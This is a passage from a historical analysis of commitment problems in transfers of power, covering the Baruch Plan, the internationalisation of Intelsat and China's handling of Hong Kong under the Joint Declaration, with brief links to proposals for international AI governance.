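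Neither the consultants nor Baruch drew up a full timetable, so the middle of the sequence is approximate. The consultants took up the question of stages only because Acheson's committee insisted. Their chapter on the transition, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, made control of raw materials the first task and left most of the rest to negotiation. Baruch made surrendering the bombs the last step, dependent on working controls.

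| Step | What the United States gives up | What the Soviet Union gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Talks in the commission | Some secret theory, almost no practical know-how | Nothing comparable |
| The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium | Its ore and its knowledge about ore | Its ore, the secrecy of its deposits and its closed borders |
| The Authority takes over dangerous plants and builds others elsewhere | Plants such as Oak Ridge and Hanford | Any such plants of its own, and with them its route to a bomb |
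| Controls are in effective operation | Bomb production, existing bombs and the remaining know-how | No bombs to give up |

The United States would have disclosed information first. The consultants thought its theoretical knowledge might shorten a rival's programme by a year or so, or make no significant difference. But early disclosures would leave the American bombs, stockpiles and plants where they were. They assured readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

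The survey of resources was the dangerous step for the Soviet Union. Baruch asked for information on world supplies, including American ones, so Zaidi and Dafoe overstate the difference when they say the United States would not reciprocate. But the information was worth much more to one side than to the other. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could stop after the survey and lose little. The Soviet Union could not make the information secret again, and American planners could use it to choose targets.

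### Gromyko reverses the order

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a proposal that put disarmament first. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that week, states would sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations. One committee would then work out how to share scientific information, and another how to make sure states complied. The proposal kept the Security Council veto.

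This order exposed the United States instead, because it would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. American engineers would still have known how to make more, but if the government complied with the ban, it might have learned too late that it needed more bombs. According to OSTI's *International control*, part of an official American history, the United States was also rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and saw the bomb as its answer to Soviet troops in Europe.

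Gromyko denied that he wanted to leave punishment to national courts. In late July he told a committee of the commission that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported at the time. But each permanent member could use its veto to block sanctions against itself. Gromyko also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

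In the autumn, the Soviet Union moved slightly towards accepting inspection. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through cables from Stalin's archive. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned on 12 October that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Foreign Minister Molotov suggested adding a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved it two days later. But Wu reports that in the later talks the Soviet side accepted only periodic inspections of declared plants, and that the majority on the commission found it had almost nothing to offer on hidden ones.

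At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based largely on the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any decision, and in March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the commission. The talks continued without result until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

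### Could Washington have bound itself?

If Moscow had accepted Baruch's sequence, the United States would have been the holder, the Authority the recipient, and the "effective operation" of the controls the trigger. Baruch did not say who would decide when the controls were operating effectively. He promised that the United States would perform once the system was "fully effective, as we finally work it out", which left the choice of certifier to the negotiations.

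The consultants had suggested that the charter might require the Authority to certify its own control of raw materials before it took on other functions. The Authority could have certified the final step too, but Moscow had little reason to trust it. Skobel'tsyn expected that any such body would probably be American in practice. If the Security Council had certified the step instead, either government could have blocked the finding. If Washington had kept the decision, it could always have asked for another year of evidence, perhaps sincerely, since nobody had run such a system before and hidden plants were hard to rule out.

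Even a willing president could not have completed the transfer alone. Baruch said openly that the American contribution was "subject of course to our constitutional processes". He had assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress. In return, the committee's chairman promised to confirm him without a hearing.

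Congress gained more control over the matter through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Truman signed in August, while the talks were under way. Wu describes two provisions with opposing effects. Under section 8, an international arrangement approved by the Senate or Congress would override conflicting parts of the act for as long as the arrangement was in force, which gave a future treaty a clear path into American law. But section 10(a)(1) barred exchanges of information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards existed. Unless a treaty displaced that rule, Congress, which answered only to American voters, would have become a second certifier of safeguards.

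Britain was already learning that a president's promise on atomic matters might not be kept. It had moved its bomb experts into the American project during the war, and Roosevelt had promised Churchill in secret agreements that full collaboration would continue afterward. In April 1946 Truman told the British that he took "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science, and he refused to help them build production plants. The new act then made it illegal to honour the agreements as the British understood them. The United States had needed British help when it made the promise, but no longer needed it when the time came to keep it. Since the United States had treated an ally this way, a rival had reason to expect worse.

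If Washington had kept its bombs after the survey, Moscow would have had few good responses. Baruch's rule against the veto would formally have applied to the United States too, since possessing the bombs would have become illegal once the transfer was due. But the final sanction was war, and the United States would have been the only state with atomic weapons. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann criticised Baruch's insistence on this rule on related grounds, arguing that a serious breach would end cooperation whatever the voting rules. The Soviet Union could have expelled the inspectors and restarted its programme, but it would already have lost time and revealed where its ore was. Its most useful leverage was its army in Europe, but fear of that army was one of Washington's main reasons for wanting to keep the bomb.

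Moscow would have been in a stronger position later, once some of the Authority's plants were on its soil. Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized such a plant might need only 12 months. The plants could have served as security for American performance, but only by giving the Soviet Union the capability that the plan aimed to prevent.

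### Bad staging or unwilling governments

One explanation of the failure is a commitment problem that the order of steps made worse. Each side feared giving up something it could not recover while the other could still choose whether to comply. Without an agreement, the Soviet Union would gain leverage, because the consultants estimated that the American monopoly would end within 5 to 20 years. Under the plan, the United States might have gained leverage instead, since it could keep producing bombs while Soviet work came under control. *Pravda* raised this objection in the first detailed attack on the plan in the Soviet press. The objection had substance, because the number of American atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. After a long transition, the United States could have had much more to surrender, and more to gain by refusing, than when the Soviet Union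 signed.

Different stages might have reduced this danger. The United States could have stopped making bombs on the day the survey began, or given up part of its stock as each region opened to inspectors. The State Department's plan of December 1945, which predated Baruch's appointment, let the parties move to a new stage before they had completed the last one. Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow, but the omission upset Truman, and Byrnes had to restore them.

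The other explanation is that neither government wanted the deal enough for better stages to have saved it. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil and apparently did not fear an arms race. Cables published by the Wilson Center show that he and Molotov worked closely on the wording of Soviet proposals, but Holloway cautions that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. By criticising the plan and offering a reasoned alternative, Moscow also made it harder for the United States to gain politically from its monopoly.

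The American side was hardly more committed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Baruch and his team would accept only a deal that required no substantial American compromise, and that by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Many officials expected the monopoly to last for years and give them diplomatic power. Some Americans wanted to use it more directly. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or suffer atomic attacks on its atomic facilities. His proposal followed the reasoning that a declining side should fight early, but Truman's government did not adopt it.

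Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more causes than were needed to produce it, and that clearer policymaking would probably not have prevented it. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or a Soviet leadership willing to accept junior status. The evidence on Stalin supports them, since he began his programme before there were any American terms to reject. But that evidence is thinner than the American record, and part of it also fits the first explanation. Gromyko reflected forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. If that memory is accurate, Stalin was unwilling at least partly because he did not believe the American promise. An offer to stop making bombs when the survey began would have tested how much that disbelief mattered, but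 Baruch's speech contained no such offer.

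## How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

Two decades after the Baruch Plan failed, the United States did hand over control of a technology it dominated. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned the first global system of communications satellites. Under an interim agreement from 1964, an American company ran the system and held most of the votes. The agreement also required the members to negotiate permanent terms within a few years. By 1979 the company had lost both its majority and its role as manager.

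### Why other states accepted American control

The United States launched the first communications satellite in 1958 and could have built a world system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives three main reasons why the United States chose to share one. It wanted to achieve a quick success in the space race, gain influence in developing countries, and prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to set up a global system with other countries. Telecommunications carriers owned half of its shares and the public owned the rest.

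European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc instead. They obtained part ownership, satellite service, access to technical information and a commitment to renegotiate. According to Forethought, all sides expected the American lead to shrink. The American negotiators therefore expected to make promises about later terms in exchange for early control, and they tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

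Postponing the final bargain was an advantage for the European states. They kept their research programmes, and membership gave them experience that could make them stronger by the time the talks began. Country B, in the reactor-fuel example, grew weaker while it waited because it had closed its research programme.

### What the 1964 agreement promised

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gave each member a quota, which fixed its votes on the governing committee and its share of the costs and satellites. Comsat's quota was 61 per cent, Britain's was 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany had 6.1 per cent each. Existing quotas would shrink as new members joined, but a 17 per cent cap on the newcomers' combined share kept Comsat above half.

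Ordinary matters needed only a majority of the votes cast, so Comsat could decide them alone if enough other members attended to make a quorum. Fourteen listed matters, including the choice of satellites, budgets and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 votes beyond Comsat's own. The other members held only 39 votes between them, so they could pass nothing without Comsat. Canada, Japan and Australia, which Washington had insisted on including as a counterweight to Europe, together held exactly 8.5 votes, so at the start Comsat also needed at least one European partner to pass a listed matter. For some decisions about the first satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes beyond Comsat's own after sixty days without agreement, which let Comsat and those three countries proceed without Europe.

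Comsat was also the system's manager. It designed the system, proposed the budgets, selected the contractors and operated the satellites, under policies that the committee set.

Article IX required the parties to renegotiate. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to convene a conference within three months of the report. The parties would aim to have new terms in force by 1 January 1970. Those terms had to protect the members' investments and give every party a chance to contribute to general policy.

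This was a duty to negotiate and did not oblige the United States to transfer anything. The report could even recommend making the interim arrangements permanent. Article XV also kept the interim terms in force until new ones replaced them, so Comsat would keep its majority for as long as the talks lasted. Because the trigger was a date, nobody had to certify that it had occurred, but reaching that date did not transfer any power.

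### The negotiations of 1969 to 1971

The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of that year, described the talks in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Leonard Marks, the delegation's first chairman, had expected one meeting to be enough, but the negotiations took 27 months. The main question was how far to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States". Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended, and most of the new members had no reason to defend Comsat's position.

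The American delegation tried to keep control over when any new terms would take effect. According to *Comsat Memoranda, 1969* (1969), it wanted them to replace the old terms once two-thirds of the parties had signed, provided that those parties' representatives held at least 80 per cent of the total investment. Comsat alone held more than half, so this would have let the United States block any terms it disliked.

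In 1970 Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that settled many of the disputes. The conference agreed on a final text in May 1971, and the agreement entered into force in February 1973, three years after the target date. Comsat kept its majority throughout the delay, but the delay does not look like a refusal to perform, because the conference had to satisfy dozens of governments. Washburn recalled that France was among the most difficult.

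### New votes and a staged change of management

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | Fixed quotas, 61 per cent for Comsat at first | Use of the satellites, up to 40 per cent for any one governor |
| What Comsat needs to block a major decision | Its own votes | Its own votes and three other governors |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat under contract for up to six years, then Intelsat's own executive |
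| Separate satellite systems | A single global system is the aim | Members may build them after consulting Intelsat |

The figure of three other governors comes from the voting rules in DIPublico's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971). A major decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. Comsat could block the first route alone if it held 40 per cent of the votes, but to block the second it needed three other governors on its side. Finding three allies on a board meant to have about twenty members was not hard for an influential country, but Comsat could no longer block decisions alone.

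Management passed to the organisation in steps, each with a deadline. At first a Secretary General handled legal and administrative work while Comsat ran the technical side under contract. The Secretary General could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but not take part in them, and had no authority to supervise the company. A Director General had to take office by the end of 1976, and Comsat then answered to the board through him. Meanwhile the board had to study permanent arrangements, using reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world, and the member states had to adopt a structure within five years. Comsat's contract was to end in February 1979, six years after the agreement entered into force. Forethought also dates the end of Comsat's term as manager to 1979, so the timetable seems to have held.

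No step depended on a finding that Intelsat's staff were ready, so Comsat could not prolong its role by arguing that they weren't. The intermediate steps also helped prepare Intelsat to take over. By the time the contract ended, its chief executive had two years' experience of supervising the work. The drawback was a slow handover, and Washburn recalled that other delegations had wanted a faster one. The Director General also had to contract out technical work "to the maximum extent practicable", so Comsat could hope for more business after 1979.

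### Why Washington performed

The strongest reason was probably that Washington wanted a single world system. A satellite call from New York to Paris needs an earth station at both ends, and only France could build the one in Paris or allow someone else to. Washington also needed other countries' votes to reserve radio frequencies for satellites. Better American technology would not have removed either need. Under Article XI of the interim agreement, members could leave on three months' notice, and a large group that left to build its own network would have taken its traffic with it. In terms of the keeping condition, the United States stood to lose cooperation that it would still need in every later year.

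The partners' money and traffic had a similar effect. The partners had agreed to pay 39 per cent of the first $200 million and owned the satellites jointly with Comsat, so Comsat could not keep the system as its own. Their traffic was also growing faster than American traffic. Washburn said Comsat's managers knew that its share would decline in any case, and took this into account when they compromised. But Comsat did give up voting power, because the interim terms guaranteed it more than half the votes whatever happened to traffic. Keeping that majority would have meant paying for more than half of the system while other countries' share of its use grew.

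Europe's progress in building satellites added to the pressure on the United States, particularly over systems separate from Intelsat. In June 1967 France and West Germany merged their satellite programmes into a joint project, Symphonie. The CIA memorandum *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) reported that the two governments wanted a better position in aerospace and a larger share of Intelsat's contracts. Foreign companies' share of those contracts had risen from nothing for the first generation of satellites to between 28 and 37 per cent for the fourth. The memorandum also said that pressure from Symphonie's backers, other West European countries and Japan had led Intelsat's members to accept regional systems in principle. The United States had opposed such systems, partly because governments could subsidise them and draw traffic away from Intelsat.

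The European threat was still weak when it produced this result. Symphonie's cost had grown from $40 million to almost $130 million, and its first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. Each satellite was to carry two television channels, while Intelsat's newest model could carry twelve. Symphonie was to launch on a Europa rocket, and that series had not yet put a payload into orbit. Europe's leverage therefore came mostly from what it might be able to do later in the 1970s, when the permanent agreement would still be in force.

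Washburn's explanation of American motives deserves some caution, since he was defending a settlement he had negotiated. He praised Comsat's management for recognising that the organisation had to change, but he also said that the company's chairman at the time seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat. The chairman's reaction makes it less likely that the American side gave up nothing it valued.

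### The dispute over launching Symphonie

The permanent agreement gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems, but it did not oblige the United States to launch the satellites. Under Article XIV, a member planning a separate international system had to consult Intelsat, whose assembly would assess whether the system was technically compatible and whether it threatened significant economic harm. The assembly's findings were only recommendations. A European government could therefore meet every requirement of the agreement and still be unable to get its satellite launched.

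The United States had used this dependence since 1965, when President Johnson restricted American help for foreign communications satellites outside Intelsat. American officials warned in an internal memorandum, now in the National Archives, that if the United States appeared willing to launch a Canadian domestic satellite wholly independent of Intelsat, it could not refuse to launch a European regional system.

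When Europe abandoned the Europa rocket, France and West Germany had to turn to the United States to launch their two Symphonie satellites. American rockets launched them from Cape Canaveral in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* reports that the contract with NASA allowed only experimental and humanitarian use, which ended the hope of a competitor to Intelsat. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* also describes an American ban on any commercial use.

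The ban did not breach the Intelsat agreement, which did not guarantee anyone a launch. It is uncertain how much the ban hurt the Europeans, because the two governments had at first called Symphonie purely experimental, and a French official had said in late 1968 that France no longer planned to operate it as a regular service. But the episode shows that the United States had given up less control than the new voting rules suggest. It transferred control of Intelsat's satellites but kept control of the rockets that any competing satellite needed, and it used those rockets to restrict a competitor that the agreement would have allowed.

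This advantage did not last long either, because American restrictions had helped persuade European governments to develop their own launcher, Ariane. They approved it in July 1973, and it was ready in 1979, the year Comsat's management contract ended.

The weak rule on separate systems later proved useful to the United States. By 1985 its regulators had approved private American satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat. Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if the assembly found significant economic harm, because the negotiators had decided against sanctions. Most other members did not want Intelsat weakened, but the agreement gave them no way to prevent it.

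### What if the American lead had been growing?

The United States negotiated Intelsat's permanent terms while it was still well ahead but expected its lead to shrink. It had reason to settle in 1971, because a conference ten years later might have given it less. The countries gaining leverage wanted the transfer, so their growth made the United States more likely to carry it out. The United States also kept its military satellites, since the agreement did not apply to systems built solely for national security. By contrast, the Baruch Plan would have required it to give up its most powerful weapon to an authority that its main rival might influence.

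Suppose instead that by 1969 European satellite research had collapsed and American companies had found a way to reach foreign customers without foreign earth stations. The United States would still have had to convene the conference, but it could have rejected every proposal and left Comsat in charge under Article XV. The 1964 agreement set no penalty for doing so. Forethought, which proposes Intelsat as a model for an international AI project, accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if its dominance is growing.

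The other members might have had more protection if Comsat's extra votes had expired on 1 January 1970 unless the members renewed them, because delay would then have hurt Comsat. But Comsat also owned the largest share of the system and employed the people who ran it, so the members would still have needed its cooperation after the extra votes expired.

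## Hong Kong's autonomy under a stronger China

Britain handed Hong Kong to China in July 1997 under a treaty in which China promised to leave the territory's way of life unchanged until 2047. The United States had given up control of Intelsat while it expected its own lead to shrink. In Hong Kong, China was gaining strength as it received control, and the conditions on its conduct took effect only after the handover.

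### Britain's weak position in the talks

China had ceded Hong Kong Island to Britain in 1842 and the southern part of the Kowloon peninsula in 1860, both without a time limit. Britain held the rest of the colony, the New Territories, on a 99-year lease that ran out in mid-1997. The leased land made up nearly nine-tenths of the colony, and the ceded areas could hardly function without it.

China regarded all three agreements as unequal treaties with no legal force, and Britain could not have defended the colony against the Chinese army. When talks began in 1982, Margaret Thatcher's government hoped to concede sovereignty but keep running the territory. China refused, and said it would announce its own plan if the two sides had not agreed by September 1984. Britain gave up the island and Kowloon along with the leased land, as the human rights group Dui Hua recounts in *Sino-British Joint Declaration*.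 When the UK government (1984) published the draft agreement, it told the people of Hong Kong that the alternative was no agreement.

Britain's one useful asset was the confidence of people who could move their money elsewhere. In September 1983, with the talks going badly, the Hong Kong dollar fell so sharply that the colonial government soon pegged it to the US dollar. China wanted to keep the territory's port and banks working and hoped to offer Taiwan similar terms later, so it had reasons to promise restraint that did not depend on British strength. But Britain had no better choice than to sign, so its signature is weak evidence that it expected China to keep its promises.

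### A fifty-year promise without a court

Thatcher and the Chinese premier, Zhao Ziyang, signed the Joint Declaration on 19 December 1984. In the text published by Hong Kong's Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau, Britain declares that it will "restore" Hong Kong and China declares that it will "resume the exercise of sovereignty", so neither had to accept the other's view of who had owned it. All of Hong Kong would pass to China on 1 July 1997. Because the transfer was set for a fixed date, the treaty didn't need anyone to certify that it was due, and it named no one to certify that the conditions that followed were met.

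China set out those conditions in the third article as its own "basic policies". Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy except in foreign affairs and defence. It would keep its laws basically unchanged and have independent courts with the power of final judgment. The law would protect freedom of speech, the press, assembly and association, and the local government would maintain public order. Hong Kong would also keep its own currency, customs territory and finances, and pay no taxes to Beijing. China would write all this into a Basic Law and leave it unchanged for 50 years.

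The treaty promised less about elections. Beijing would appoint the chief executive "on the basis of the results of elections or consultations to be held locally". An annex required an elected legislature but did not specify who could vote. The Basic Law, which China adopted in 1990, made universal suffrage the ultimate aim for choosing both the chief executive and the legislature.

Both governments registered the treaty at the United Nations in June 1985, but none of its eight articles provides for a court or an arbitrator. China does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so Britain cannot take a dispute there without Chinese consent. The treaty created only a Joint Liaison Group of diplomats. According to *The Sino-British Joint Declaration on the Future of Hong Kong*, the two sides agreed that it would not be an organ of power. The annex on the group,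 in the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau's *The Joint Declaration*, gave it no role in supervising Hong Kong's administration and ended its work on 1 January 2000, when more than 47 of the 50 years remained.

The Basic Law gave China the final say on what the promises meant. Article 158 gives the power of interpretation to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Hong Kong's courts may interpret the law when they decide cases. But when a case depends on a provision about Beijing's responsibilities or its relationship with Hong Kong, the Court of Final Appeal must ask the Standing Committee for an interpretation and follow it. Article 159 forbids amendments that contravene China's established policies towards Hong Kong, but it does not provide for an independent court to review amendments, a safeguard that South Africa's negotiators adopted for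 their new constitution.

### How far the balance shifted

The World Bank's figures for national output, in current US dollars and rounded here, show how the economic balance changed.

| | 1984 | 1997 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $460 billion | $1,560 billion | $2,700 billion |
| Mainland China | $260 billion | $960 billion | $14,700 billion |
| Hong Kong | $34 billion | $177 billion | $345 billion |
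| Hong Kong's output as a share of the mainland's | 13 per cent | 18 per cent | 2 per cent |

Britain's economy was larger than China's when the two countries signed the Joint Declaration and still larger at the handover, so Britain's weakness in the talks came from geography and the lease. China gained its economic advantage later, and by 2020 its economy was more than five times the size of Britain's. Hong Kong's output nearly doubled after 1997, while the mainland's grew about fifteenfold.

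### From restraint to a narrower reading

China's first act at the handover was to replace the legislature elected in 1995 with a provisional body, picked by a committee that China had chosen. The last governor, Chris Patten, had widened the vote for that election without Beijing's agreement, and China had warned that it would not accept the result. Britain had tried to strengthen Hong Kong's institutions shortly before it lost control, and China could undo the attempt at once.

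For some years after that, Beijing mostly held back. Directly elected seats in the legislature rose from 20 of 60 in 1998 to 30 of 60 in 2004. The Standing Committee first used its power of interpretation in 1999, after the Hong Kong government asked it to overturn a Court of Final Appeal ruling on who could live in the territory. In 2004 the Committee used the power on its own initiative, requiring Hong Kong to get its consent before starting to change how the territory chose its leaders.

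The main test came in 2003, when the Hong Kong government introduced a bill under Article 23 of the Basic Law, which requires Hong Kong to pass its own laws against treason, secession and subversion. About half a million people marched against the bill. The government withdrew it, and Beijing did not legislate in Hong Kong's place.

China began to assert its authority over Hong Kong more strongly in 2014. *The Practice of the "One Country, Two Systems" Policy* (2014), published in June by China's State Council Information Office, described Hong Kong's autonomy as a power that the central leadership delegates. On 31 August the Standing Committee decided that the public could elect the chief executive in 2017, but only from two or three candidates, each supported by more than half of a nominating committee. Most of that committee's members were likely to be loyal to Beijing. Protesters occupied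 several main roads for 79 days, and the legislature voted the plan down in 2015. Britain did not call the decision a breach, and the Joint Declaration would have given it little basis for doing so, since it allowed the chief executive to be chosen through "consultations" instead of an election.

Britain first declared a serious breach of the Joint Declaration in 2016, after a Hong Kong bookseller who sold gossipy books about Chinese leaders disappeared from the city and turned up in mainland custody. Britain concluded that he had not gone willingly. On 30 June 2017, the eve of the twentieth anniversary of the handover, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang said the Joint Declaration was a historical document that no longer had any practical significance and did not bind China's management of Hong Kong. Britain replied that the treaty remained in force.

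### The security law and the new elections

In 2019 Hong Kong's government proposed a bill that would have let it send suspects to mainland courts. Huge marches followed, then months of violent clashes between protesters and police. The government withdrew the bill, but the protests continued. In November, pro-democracy candidates won more than four-fifths of the seats in local elections.

On 30 June 2020 the Standing Committee passed a National Security Law for Hong Kong and added it to the Basic Law's list of national laws that apply there, so the local legislature did not vote on it. The law's first article lists the "full and faithful implementation" of One Country, Two Systems among its purposes, in the Beijing municipal government's translation. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life in prison. The chief executive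 chooses which judges may hear these cases. A mainland security office in the city is outside the jurisdiction of Hong Kong's courts and can, in some circumstances, send a case to the mainland for trial. The Standing Committee also has the power to interpret the law.

In March 2021, Beijing rewrote Hong Kong's electoral rules. The legislature grew from 70 seats to 90, but the number of directly elected seats fell from 35 to 20. The national security police now check every candidate before a committee vets them, and nobody can challenge the committee's decisions in court, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026). Britain had already declared two breaches of the Joint Declaration in 2020, one over the security law and one over the removal of opposition legislators. After the electoral changes, it declared China to be in a state of "ongoing non-compliance".

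The same report describes the effect by the end of 2025. No pro-democracy candidates stood in December's legislative election, and turnout was 31.9 per cent. A week later the Democratic Party, which had held seats from before the handover until 2021, voted to disband. Authorities made 69 more national security arrests during the year, although officials had promised the law would affect only a "handful" of people. Jimmy Lai, a British national and founder of the newspaper *Apple Daily*, received a 20-year sentence in February 2026.

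In its next report, covering January to June 2026, Britain criticised the widening use of security legislation, including changes in March that gave police more power to demand passwords and seize property, according to Infobae's *Pekín acusa a Londres de injerencia por críticas en informe sobre situación* (2026). A British minister repeated the finding of non-compliance on 6 November 2026 in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Sino-British Joint Declaration* (2026).

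China has kept other promises. The UK Foreign Office found no evidence of executive interference in civil and commercial cases, or in criminal cases unrelated to national security. Its March report also concluded that Hong Kong still had a high degree of autonomy in economic, monetary and financial affairs. The campaign group Hong Kong Watch called that finding "concerning" in *UK Foreign Office publishes latest six-monthly report on Hong Kong*. Beijing has thus broadly kept the terms that make Hong Kong useful to it as a financial centre, while restricting the freedoms that allowed organised opposition. Applying the keeping condition to each clause separately would predict this pattern.

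### The two legal cases

Britain argues that the Joint Declaration is a binding treaty whose promises run until 2047. It says that national security legislation has undermined freedoms the treaty explicitly protects, and that the 2021 changes removed much of the political autonomy China had guaranteed. It bases its six-monthly reports on the treaty's first annex, where China set out its policies in detail.

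The Chinese Embassy in the UK said in its *Embassy Spokesperson on the UK's Six-monthly Report on Hong Kong* (2026) that the Joint Declaration was essentially about China resuming sovereignty and gave Britain no right to interfere. The Chinese foreign ministry's office in Hong Kong has also said that the provisions relating to Britain were all fulfilled with the handover and follow-up work, according to The Standard's *Commissioners office of Chinese foreign ministry urges Britain to stop interfering*. On this view, Hong Kong's autonomy rests on the Chinese constitution and the Basic Law, which are China's own affair.

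Beijing also argues that national security was always the central government's power. Its security office in Hong Kong said in People's Daily's *White paper on Hong Kong provides guidance for safeguarding national security* that the city had failed for years to pass the laws Article 23 required, leaving the country's security undefended. The Hong Kong government adds in *HKSAR Government strongly condemns and firmly rejects the UK six-monthly report* (2026) that international human rights law allows restrictions on rights for national security. On elections, the *White paper on Hong Kong's democratic development* (2021) from China's State Council Information Office opens with a chapter that says Hong Kong had no democracy under British colonial rule.

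The treaty's text supports Britain's view that the promises still bind. The policies appear as China's declaration, but in the seventh article both governments "agree to implement the preceding declarations", and the eighth makes the declaration and its annexes equally binding. A promise to keep policies unchanged for 50 years after the handover is also hard to read as one that China had fully performed at the handover. China is right that Britain has no supervisory role, but a party to a treaty can object to a breach without one.

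Britain's case is less certain on some of the specific violations. The treaty did not promise that voters would directly elect any particular share of the legislature, so Britain's objection to the 2021 changes rests more on autonomy and free political expression than on the number of directly elected seats. On security, China can cite its responsibility for defence and foreign affairs, while Britain can cite the clause that leaves public order to Hong Kong. Article 23 of the Basic Law also says that Hong Kong shall pass its security laws "on its own", which is hard to reconcile with a law passed in Beijing.

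In the terms used for Country A's joint board, China's conduct is mostly reinterpretation. China still says it is honouring One Country, Two Systems, and it has not tried to leave the treaty or invoked the doctrine of changed circumstances. Invoking that doctrine would imply that the treaty still imposed obligations China needed to escape.

### Why Beijing acted in 2020

Hong Kong's economy shrank relative to the mainland's, which may have weakened China's reasons for restraint, but the decline does not closely match the timing of the security law. Hong Kong's output had already fallen to about 3 per cent of the mainland's by 2014, six years before the law. That share also understates what China stood to lose, because more than half of the mainland's foreign direct investment still arrived through Hong Kong, and many Chinese companies raised money there. If Beijing had stopped caring about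 this business, it would have had less reason to preserve the currency, the free movement of capital and the commercial courts. It may instead have judged that it could restrict political freedoms and still keep most of the business.

The 2019 protests fit the dates much better. The security law came about a year after the first large marches, and the electoral changes followed an opposition attempt to win a majority in the legislature. Beijing's own account is consistent with this. In its February 2026 white paper, it calls the unrest a Hong Kong version of a "color revolution", according to China Daily (2026), and the Hong Kong government's *The Law of the People's Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2021) has the phrase "Restore Stability" on its cover. The protests gave Beijing more to gain from setting its promises aside, because keeping them now meant accepting a movement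 that might win elections and was asking foreign governments for sanctions.

But protest alone cannot explain Beijing's response, because the marches of 2003 led to a retreat. Hong Kong's output was then about a tenth of the mainland's, and China's economy was smaller than Britain's. The comparison is imperfect, since the protests of 2019 lasted much longer and were more violent, and China had a different leader. Xi Jinping took power in 2012, before the narrower readings of 2014 and 2017, and a less assertive leader might have used the same strength differently. Those readings show that Beijing had begun to loosen its obligations before the 2019 protests gave it an urgent reason to act. They may also have helped cause the protests, by convincing many residents that elections would not get them what they wanted.

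The treaty had lacked a penalty for breach since 1984, so that absence cannot explain the date either, but it helps explain why Britain could not change the outcome. China's main loss from a breach would have been the damage to Hong Kong's economy, and that loss shrank relative to China as China grew. Nothing in the treaty would become more valuable to China as its power increased. The protests therefore best explain when Beijing acted, and China's greater strength is a plausible reason why it did not retreat as it had in 2003.

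### What the response cost China

The United States imposed the heaviest sanctions. In July 2020 it ended most of Hong Kong's separate treatment in trade and export controls, and in August it froze any American assets of 11 officials, including the chief executive, Carrie Lam. She later said she kept piles of cash at home because she had no bank account. But these measures did not threaten the city's economy. Goods made in Hong Kong and sold to the United States were a tiny part of its exports, most of which originated elsewhere. Congress also authorised penalties on banks that dealt with the officials, but the Treasury named none in its early reports under that law. Cutting a large Hong Kong bank off from the dollar would have hurt China far more than these measures did, but it would also have hurt many American and British companies.

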